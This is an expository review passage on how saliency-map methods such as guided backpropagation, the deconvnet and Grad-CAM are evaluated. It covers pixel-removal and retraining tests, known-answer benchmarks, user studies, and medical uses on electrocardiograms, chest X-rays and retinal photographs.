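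A converse test can catch some of the methods that pass weight randomisation. Researchers alter a network without changing its behaviour, and the map should stay the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, pairs the two tests. In the version it describes, the altered network cancels a constant shift in the input. Guided backpropagation passes this version because every activation, and so every mask, stays the same. It fails if the alteration is the pair of cancelling hidden units from the earlier example.

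## Tests with removed pixels and with known answers

A saliency map can change when a network's weights change and still mark the wrong pixels. To test whether a map marks the right ones, researchers either remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls, or build a task in which they already know which part of the image holds the answer. The grey-square test of 2013 also covered parts of a photograph, but researchers moved the square through every position, whereas in a removal test they remove pixels in the order the map ranks them.

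### A removal curve for nine pixels

The cat-and-dog network from the first section has nine pixels with the values 0 to 8, and its cat logit is 5.5. The deconvnet map of that logit has three non-zero values: 1.5 at the bottom right, 1 at the bottom middle and 0.5 at the middle right. Suppose we black out these pixels in that order by setting each to 0, and compute the logit after every step. For comparison, we do the same with the pixels along the top row, an order that doesn't depend on the network.

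| Pixels removed | Cat logit, deconvnet ranking | Cat logit, top row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −5 | 4.5 |

A single number can summarise each curve. If f₀ is the score for the intact image and f₁ to f_L are the scores after each removal, the area over the curve is

[(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

The deconvnet ranking gets (0 + 3 + 6.5 + 10.5)/4 = 5, and the top row gets (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A larger area means influential pixels come earlier in the ranking.

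The gradient map does slightly worse than the deconvnet here. Three of its pixels tie for second place, but even with the ties broken in its favour its area is 4.75. The two rankings then differ only in the last step, and that step is misleading. The first filter, which supports "cat", is already inactive by then. The logit falls from −1 to −5 because the second filter responds to dark patches, and blacking out the pixels in the bottom-right corner has created one.

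### The comparison of 2015

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used this kind of score to compare the deconvnet, the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided each image into regions of 9×9 pixels and replaced the regions with random colours, starting with the one the map ranked highest. After 100 regions, they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times with new random colours, on 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. MIT Places and SUN397 consist of scenes, and they used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both.

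Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three collections. The deconvnet came second, well ahead of a random order. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the SUN397 photographs being different from the classifier's training images, so that the derivative describes how the network behaves on inputs for which it had little training.

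They published the areas as curves and tabulated the file sizes of the maps. On ImageNet the average map took up 177 kilobytes for the gradient, 164 for the deconvnet and 154 for layer-wise relevance propagation. They took a small file as a sign of a good map, because noise compresses badly. But a map with little noise can still be wrong, so file size adds little to the removal scores.

The deconvnet outperformed the gradient on this test, but that doesn't show that the gradient was inaccurate. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and filling a 9×9 region with random colours is a very large one. All five researchers had helped to invent the method that performed best.

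### Retraining after removal

The problem in the last step of the nine-pixel example also affects real networks. Removing pixels may lower the score because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on, rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so lost information accounted for only 13 points of the 76-point fall.

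Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore adds a training step:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged images and measure their accuracy on the damaged test images.

A ranking is better if accuracy falls further when the inputs it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all the useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

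The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes) after 90% of the pixels are removed. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that uses no network.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
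| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 15.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |

Guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking and the edge detector on all three collections. But with only 10% of the pixels removed, it was slightly better than random on each: 72.3% against 72.7% on ImageNet, 80.1% against 80.7% on Food 101 and 58.5% against 60.1% on Birdsnap. Its very highest-ranked pixels therefore carried a little more information than average. These figures come from Hooker and colleagues' own results, but contradict their statement that guided backpropagation lost to the random ranking at every level of removal.

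Part of the failure at 90% removal probably comes from how the test ranked negative values. Guided maps have positive and negative values side by side along an edge, and the researchers ranked pixels from most positive to most negative. The last 10% of pixels, which stayed in the picture, would therefore trace many of the same edges as the first 10%. Squaring the values before ranking removes their signs. This improved guided backpropagation by about eight points at 90% removal and put it slightly ahead of random ranking.

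Averaging squared maps over 15 noisy copies of the image gave a much larger improvement, shown in the last row of the table. Hooker and colleagues didn't know why this worked so well, but they noticed that removing pixels according to these maps took out whole objects, while using the plain maps took out more widely scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a retrained network can do without many scattered ones. The score therefore depends on how clumped the marked pixels are, as well as on whether they are in the right place.

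Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a network retrained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order guided backpropagation ranked them. Grad-CAM, whose heat maps are smooth, was among the best methods. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its score to about the same level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM well ahead on CIFAR-10, and found that guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradient, a stricter related method, performed similarly to each other.

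The grey filling can leak information too. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the outline, and a method that draws sharp outlines will seem to have removed nothing important. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), later work showed that a fixed filling can confound removal scores. That work led to tests such as ROAD, which fill the gaps with values closer to those in ordinary images.

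All this makes the 2018 result weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the table suggests. A new network could classify images without the pixels that guided backpropagation marked, but the original network may have relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the maps. The result does rule out using a raw guided map as a list of the pixels that carry the information.

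### CLEVR-XAI: questions about one object among several

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tested explanations without removing pixels. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. Their 39,761 simple questions each concern a single object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scenes can also output exactly which pixels belong to the object each question is about. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or positions.

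The tested network has a small convolutional part that processes the image and a separate part that processes the question. Fully connected layers then combine their outputs and choose one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues scored each map in two ways:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the map's total value that falls on the right object.
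- **Rank accuracy** uses only the order of the pixels. If the object covers K pixels, it is the share of the map's K highest pixels that lie on the object.

If a map has the values 5, 1, 3 and 1 and the object covers the first two pixels, the mass accuracy is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. The two highest values are at the first and third pixels, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5.

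These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Mass on the right object | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

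The right object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so an even map would score about 0.03. Guided backpropagation puts 58% of its total on the right object and only 14% on the others, although the others together cover about five times the area. Results were similar on the harder questions, where guided backpropagation had a mass accuracy of 0.65 on the objects that a question singles out and the deconvnet had 0.17.

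For guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, the table shows the better of the two variants that Arras and colleagues tried. Guided backpropagation worked best when they changed every ReLU in the network, and scored about 0.10 lower when they changed only those in the convolutional layers. The deconvnet scored close to zero with every ReLU changed, and about 0.15 higher with only the convolutional ones changed. A likely reason is that the question takes effect in the fully connected layers, by determining which units are active. The deconvnet has no forward mask, so if it runs through those layers too, its signal passes through units that the question had switched off.

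The deconvnet was also at a disadvantage because this network shrinks its feature maps with a stride of 2 and has no max pooling, which left the deconvnet without switches. It had already failed on a network of that kind in 2014. The ImageNet classifier in the 2015 comparison did have max pooling. The deconvnet's low score here is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a network that pools.

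Grad-CAM did poorly because the last feature map is only 7×7, so one of its cells covers roughly 330 pixels of the image, while the small objects average 189. Maps this coarse can't score well on this benchmark, but they have an advantage in the CIFAR-10 retraining test, where Grad-CAM did well. Resolution affects the scores in both tests regardless of how faithful the maps are.

The scores also depend on each method's settings. Arras and colleagues used the known answers to choose the best settings for each method, including how to combine the colour channels. Integrated gradients, for instance, needs a reference image, and its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when that image was black. In practice, users don't have the known answers to guide these choices. Guided backpropagation has few settings, so its score is probably closer to what a user would get.

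The good score seems to conflict with the randomisation tests and with the finding that guided maps hardly change when a different class is chosen. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation and retraining take the network too far from its real task. Another explanation allows both results to be correct. CLEVR-XAI varies the question, which changes the forward pass and its mask, but always starts the backward pass from the network's own answer. Choosing a different class would change only the signal at the top of the backward pass. A test of class sensitivity would keep the question about the sphere and compare the maps for "metal" and "rubber". The benchmark shows that a guided map can find the object the network attended to, but doesn't show that the map can explain why the answer was metal.

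### When the answer is the main object

One object dominates most test photographs, so any map that outlines it will do well in a removal test. Samek and colleagues found that the methods beat random removal by more on ImageNet than on the cluttered scenes, and gave ImageNet's clearer objects as one reason.

Tests that compare a map with a hand-drawn box or outline have the same weakness. The pointing game, a common version, counts how often the brightest pixel lies on the object, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that such annotations are only a stand-in for the evidence a network uses. If the network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map would highlight the water but score lower than a map of the boat. This happens in practice. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does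 Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found cases in which networks predicted well while their maps had a precision near zero inside the annotated regions.

CLEVR-XAI avoids the problem by having several objects in the scene and making only one of them relevant. Another solution is to keep the image fixed and compare networks that have learned to use different parts of it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs, and they included the deconvnet. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs:

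- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the answer.
- Half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was no clue.
- No photograph had it.

The networks in the first group used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. The second group scored 0.89 in both cases. A faithful method should therefore have given the watermark much more importance in the first group than in the second.

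The deconvnet hardly distinguished between the two groups. Clark and colleagues measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Across these two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% of the variation in this measure for the deconvnet, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained 2%. For the other four methods, which included integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, whether the network had learned to use it explained at most 3%. With all three groups included, the presence of a watermark explained 45% of the variation for the deconvnet, close to the 39% for an edge detector that used no network.

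They then inverted the colour coding so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. Several methods gave the watermark less importance than before. The deconvnet and the edge detector still highlighted it, which suggests that the deconvnet was responding more to the watermark's edges than to its brightness.

The deconvnet gave the watermark the most importance in the third group, the networks trained without watermarks. Although this looks like a mistake, some of that importance may be accurate, because these networks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on images with the misleading watermark.

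A pixel can also be useful to a network without containing any information about the answer. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give a minimal example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is interference. The best way to recover the signal is to compute x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1. The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation would all give (1, −1), since there is no ReLU. This correctly describes what the model does, but x₂ on its own contains no information about s.

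Some benchmarks count x₂ as a false positive. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) defined the right answer as the pixels statistically related to the class, and found that popular methods were often no better than random rankings or edge detectors. In versions of that test with smooth noise, a network can use the background to subtract the noise from the shapes it has to recognise, so a map that marks the background may be faithful and still fail. This is a less convincing explanation for failing the watermark test, because the second group scored about the same with and without the watermark.

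### Scores for one class against another

Most removal tests measure the score of a single class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026) that such tests can't establish whether a map shows why a network chose one class over a similar one.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "husky" and 0.3 for "shih-tzu". Blacking out the whole dog lowers both to 0.05. Blacking out only the markings on the face lowers "husky" to 0.2 and raises "shih-tzu" to 0.6. A map that highlights the whole dog gets a higher ordinary removal score than one that highlights only the markings, because "husky" falls by 0.55 instead of 0.4, even though the network used the markings to tell the two breeds apart.

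One of the new scores that Elisha and colleagues propose captures this. It removes a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, and takes the area under the curve of

P(rival class) − P(predicted class)

In the example, this difference is 0 without the dog and 0.4 without the markings. A method that outlines the main object regardless of the class would do badly on this test, so guided backpropagation probably would too.

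### Where the two methods place now

The deconvnet performed poorly in the recent watermark study. Two other benchmarks from 2026 include the plain gradient but neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation. Cedro and Chlebus used rank accuracy from CLEVR-XAI to compare five methods on eleven networks and found that larger networks did not reliably produce better-placed maps.

The other benchmark, in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses both deletion and its reverse, insertion, which adds regions to a blank image and measures how soon the score recovers. The methods that scored best search for the right regions by masking parts of the image and rerunning the network each time. With 64 regions, a search that tries every remaining region at each step takes 2,080 forward passes, compared with a single backward pass for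 guided backpropagation. The search methods also choose regions by nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, which explains some of their lead. But they directly measure how masking affects the network, while a guided map only suggests which regions to try.

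## Studies with people and use in medicine and science

Removal tests and benchmarks with known answers score a map without anyone looking at it, but in practice people use these maps for different purposes. A radiologist may want to locate the diseased part of a scan. An engineer may want to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A patient may want a justification for a diagnosis. A map that helps with one of these can be useless for the others. For example, an accurate outline of a lung doesn't explain why the network diagnosed pneumonia.

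### Guided Grad-CAM

A map can justify a decision only if it depends on the class, and guided maps hardly do. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried to add this dependence by multiplying the guided map by a coarse heat map for the chosen class. Let y be the logit of that class, A₁ to A_K the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and Z the number of positions in each map.

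1. Average the derivative of the logit over each feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where the sum runs over all positions.
2. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: L = max(α₁A₁ + … + α_K A_K, 0). This is the Grad-CAM heat map.
3. Enlarge L to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map.

Suppose a photograph has only four pixels, with a striped cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the guided map is the same for both classes:

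| | Cat's stripe | Cat's plain fur | Dog's eye | Dog's fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, either class | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Heat map for "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM for "cat" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat map for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The product of the heat map and the guided map separates the two animals. But the stripe gets four times the value of the plain fur only because the guided map already had that ratio, and it had the same ratio for "dog". In VGG-16 the heat map has 14×14 cells, each covering 16×16 pixels of the photograph, so almost all detail finer than that comes from the guided map.

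Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Grad-CAM highlights a cat's stripes when the class is "tiger cat", and that stripes matter for predicting this kind of cat. But they also show that guided backpropagation produces very similar maps of the same photograph for "tiger cat" and "boxer". The stripes would therefore appear whether or not the network used them to recognise a tiger cat.

The method also helps little when two classes compete for the same object. Eriksson and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heat maps for the two most likely bird species looked much alike when computed from logits, which Guided Grad-CAM also uses. If both factors are nearly the same for the two species, so is their product. (Guided Grad-CAM also failed the 2018 randomisation test.)

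Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps for 2,510 photographs with the effect of hiding patches of each image. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Combining the guided map with the Grad-CAM heat map therefore raised the correlation by only 0.007. Hiding whole patches is too coarse to test fine detail, so these results don't show whether the detail in the guided map is right.

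### Naming the class and choosing the better network

The same 2016 paper tested the maps on people. The researchers used photographs containing objects from exactly two categories and made a map for each category. They showed the maps to 43 online workers and asked which of the two categories each map depicted, so guessing would be right half the time. There were 90 combinations of photograph and category, and each map got nine answers.

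| Backward pass | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | 61.23% |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |

(The paper calls Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four methods while giving the same figure for the deconvnet version, so one of the two numbers may be a slip.)

With either method alone, viewers' accuracy was fairly close to chance, as expected from maps that hardly depend on the class. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, a viewer gives the same answer both times and is right once. The researchers concluded that the deconvnet distinguishes classes better than guided backpropagation. The nine-point gap could easily be chance, since the study used only 90 combinations, although Nie and colleagues later found a slight difference in the same direction. The improvement from Grad-CAM is more convincing, but viewers still chose the wrong category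 almost four times in ten.

The task measures whether people can tell which class the researchers selected. A map must pass this test to justify a decision, but a hand-drawn outline of a cat would also pass easily, even though it contains no information about the network. The experiment also lacked a useful control, Grad-CAM multiplied by the photograph itself, which would have tested whether the guided map helped viewers.

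In another experiment, 54 workers rated whether AlexNet or VGG-16 seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, with 79.09 out of 100 on a standard score against AlexNet's 69.20. The workers saw one map from each network for photographs that both had classified correctly, and gave ratings on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16's average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 meant "slightly more reliable".

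People therefore picked the better network from the maps alone, but it is much less clear that the maps showed them its accuracy. VGG-16 uses small filters, and Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduces the fine detail of a photograph even when VGG-16's weights are random. Viewers may have preferred the sharper picture. Comparing one pair of networks can't separate the effect of sharpness from that of accuracy, though adding maps from an untrained VGG-16 would have helped.

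### Predicting a network's behaviour and finding its faults

Asking people to predict what a network will do is a stricter test of their understanding. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a classifier of huskies and wolves with a deliberate bias, so that participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its answers badly. During the participants' training, one group saw images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, and another saw only the images and predictions. A control group saw a map computed from the image without the classifier. These uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers than having no map.

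That result is a reason for caution about guided backpropagation, because much of what its maps show would also appear in a map made without the trained network. Its maps may do harm by giving viewers a wrong idea and appearing to support it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a heat map to expose a fault in a network. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on the test set rose from 82% to 90%. This is reasonable evidence that the fault was real. However, they used only Grad-CAM, so the case is no evidence that guided backpropagation can expose such faults.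 Counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use systematically and included guided backpropagation. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. In normal networks, fewer than 10% switched.

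They then used the visual similarity of maps to answer three questions:

- If the engineer knows about the cue, does the reliant network's map mark it?
- If the engineer doesn't know and has only images without the cue, do the reliant network's maps differ from a normal network's?
- If an image contains the cue, does a normal network's map falsely suggest reliance on it?

Saliency maps could confirm a visible cue that the engineer already suspected, such as the tag. They did less well with the blurred background, didn't reliably reveal unknown cues, and sometimes raised false alarms. Unknown cues are hard to find partly because even a perfect map can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has none. False alarms are a particular concern for guided backpropagation, because its backward pass redraws sharp edges and so tends to redraw printed letters whether or not the network relies on them. The deconvnet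 behaved similarly in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

In the user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method tested. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the fault. With the warning, only a method that measures reliance on concepts chosen in advance helped, and only when the cues were visible. There is little reason to expect guided backpropagation to have done better than SmoothGrad, since its maps depend less on the network's upper layers.

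In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw each image with the model's prediction and a gradient-type map. *Two4Two* (2021) cites this as one of two studies in which users relied mainly on the predictions. A tester who sees a husky labelled "beagle" can reject the classifier without using the map.

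*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in general. Some found benefits, but more found no effect, and in some cases performance got worse. Maps also led people to assume the AI was right and to agree with wrong predictions, which is a serious risk when someone offers a map as a justification.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, published in October 2026, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average rating of the explanation types tested. One surgeon complained that the map "focuses more on the most obvious anatomical delineations" and less on the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous. These are opinions rather than measurements of performance, but the same complaint could apply to guided backpropagation maps.

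### Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiograms

Medical researchers still use guided backpropagation. In July 2026, *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* applied it to brain scans in Parkinson's disease to see whether its maps marked biologically meaningful patterns. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for the heart in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*.

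People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra strand of conducting tissue between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. Electrical signals take this shortcut and activate part of the lower chambers early, which can cause dangerous rhythms. Doctors treat the condition by destroying the strand, so they need to know where it is. An electrocardiogram gives indirect evidence of its location through twelve voltage traces called leads. The main spike in each trace, the QRS complex, records the activation of the lower chambers. The shortcut gives this spike a slurred start, known as the delta wave.

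Ragonesi and colleagues used a convolutional network to assign electrocardiograms to one of 24 regions of the heart. The 8,842 recordings came from a simulation of one healthy person's heart and torso, with shortcuts placed at thousands of positions. They treated each recording as an image 200 time steps high and 12 leads wide. The network had three convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, and assigned 95.03% of the test recordings to the right region.

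For guided backpropagation, the researchers started from the logit of a region and applied the usual two conditions at each ReLU, which gave a value for every lead at every time step. They also computed Grad-CAM and multiplied the two maps. Because no convolutional layer in this network shrinks its input, the Grad-CAM map already had 200×12 values and did not need to be enlarged. The objection that the fine detail in the combined map comes only from guided backpropagation is therefore weaker here than for photographs.

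The researchers examined only recordings that the network had classified correctly. They grouped recordings of similar shape within each region, and the specialist who had generated the data looked for a physiological interpretation of the maps. Grad-CAM's maps spread over many leads, while guided backpropagation highlighted particular ones. All the methods highlighted the QRS complex and the delta wave. For shortcuts on the right side of the heart, the highlights were mostly in leads V1 and V2, as expected from the anatomy.

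The agreement on the QRS complex is weak evidence, because the researchers had cut every recording to the 200 milliseconds around it, which left little else to highlight. They also interpreted the maps flexibly, relating those concentrated in a few leads to a local disturbance and those spread over many to activation that began outside the normal conduction system. Both interpretations may be correct, but it is hard to say what kind of map would have counted as a failure.

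They also calculated how much each lead contributed. For a given region, a lead's importance is

(sum of |M| in this lead) / (sum of |M| in all leads)

where M is the Guided Grad-CAM map and the sums cover all correctly classified recordings. V2 came first, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. An independent analysis of the same simulated data had also found that V2 changes most with the position of the shortcut. The network may well have relied on V2 for that reason. But guided maps tend to resemble their input, so a lead with large, variable deflections might score highly whatever the network relied on. Flattening V2 in the test recordings and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

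Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in a journal under the same title. It describes the study as preliminary and adds sanity checks and a review by a cardiologist co-author. The network now treats the first and last leads as neighbours, and its accuracy is 94.12%. V2 is still the most important lead, but aVR and aVL come next for the left side of the heart and V1 for the right. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on the same data therefore gave different rankings below V2. The index describes a particular network, so it isn't a reliable ranking of which leads are medically informative.

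Ragonesi and colleagues present the maps as a way to justify the network's decisions by making them transparent. Their comparison mostly tests whether the maps locate meaningful parts of the signal. In the 2025 version, the correct region was the network's second choice in 39 of 44 errors, so the decision was often between two regions, and a justification would need to show what favoured one over the other. The study also does not test irrelevant cues, such as hospital tags or differences between machines, because its simulated recordings from one heart contain none.

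Researchers can also score the maps against the parts of a recording that experts have marked as important. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) did this for electrocardiograms, using overlap and rank correlation. Most work of this kind has used medical images.

### Scores against doctors' annotations

Comparing a map with annotations tests whether it locates disease, which is harder than locating a conspicuous structure. In 2023, for example, *Novel deep learning method for coronary artery tortuosity detection through coronary angiography* tested a network that detects abnormally twisted arteries and showed its maps for four sample X-ray images. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artery more clearly than the gradient did. But dye makes the artery stand out in such images, so an edge detector would probably find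 it too, and the map doesn't show which bends led to the diagnosis.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scored eight methods on chest X-rays. Doctors had outlined each pneumothorax, a pocket of air beside the lung, and drawn boxes around areas of pneumonia. The table gives the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation has a higher map value than a random pixel outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The "average annotation" is a single map that averages other patients' annotations.

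| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.687 | 0.763 |
| Average annotation | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |

On one measure, guided backpropagation scored lower than the average annotation for both pneumothorax and pneumonia. Arun and colleagues preferred a measure that gives less credit for ignoring a large background. On that measure, guided backpropagation did not differ significantly from the average annotation for pneumothorax and scored lower for pneumonia. The average annotation is the same for every patient, so a doctor would have learned at least as much about the location from a drawing of where the disease usually occurs.

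Guided maps from the trained network did better than those from a network with random weights for pneumothorax, but only about as well for pneumonia. Multiplying the guided maps by Grad-CAM improved their pneumonia score, but Grad-CAM alone scored higher. Scoring against boxes puts guided maps at a disadvantage, because they consist mainly of thin lines and most of a box is interior. If the goal is to locate the disease, Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to do so.

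Eye specialists reportedly rated guided backpropagation highly in a study by Singh and colleagues. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes the study as evaluating 13 methods on a network for three retinal diseases. Specialists may like a map because its details look familiar, so a high rating is not evidence that the map is accurate.

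Guided backpropagation did better on one type of retinal damage. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) tested ten heatmapping methods, including the deconvnet, on three networks that detect diabetic eye disease. They divided each of 54 photographs into a 10×10 grid and measured what fraction of the 15 cells that experts had marked as most damaged were also among the map's top 15. Random choice would score about 0.15. The 30 combinations scored between 0.21 and 0.51, with VGG-16 and Grad-CAM scoring highest.

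For microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, ResNet-50 with guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.42. A method that preserves fine detail might well help with such small spots. The result would be more convincing if it held on new photographs, because picking the best of 30 combinations favours those that scored well by chance. The grid also ignores where a spot lies within its cell, so the score doesn't measure detail finer than a cell.

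Many newer evaluations turn the map into a region by keeping all pixels above a threshold, then measure its overlap with the annotation. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, showed on 500 images of skin lesions that the choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of methods. At a threshold of 0.3, a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored 0.198, higher than the 0.157 of LIME, a method that hides parts of the image. At 0.7, its score fell to 0.054, while LIME's was still 0.157.

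Even with a good measure, a low score can be hard to interpret. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, published in September 2026, the network that classified best had the worst-placed maps. Its Grad-CAM regions touched the tumour in 24% of the images, compared with 78% for one of the weaker networks. The maps may have been wrong, or the network may have used something outside the tumour. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax although much of the tube may lie outside the annotated area. If a network relied on the tube, an accurate map would score badly at locating the disease, but it would alert an engineer to that reliance.
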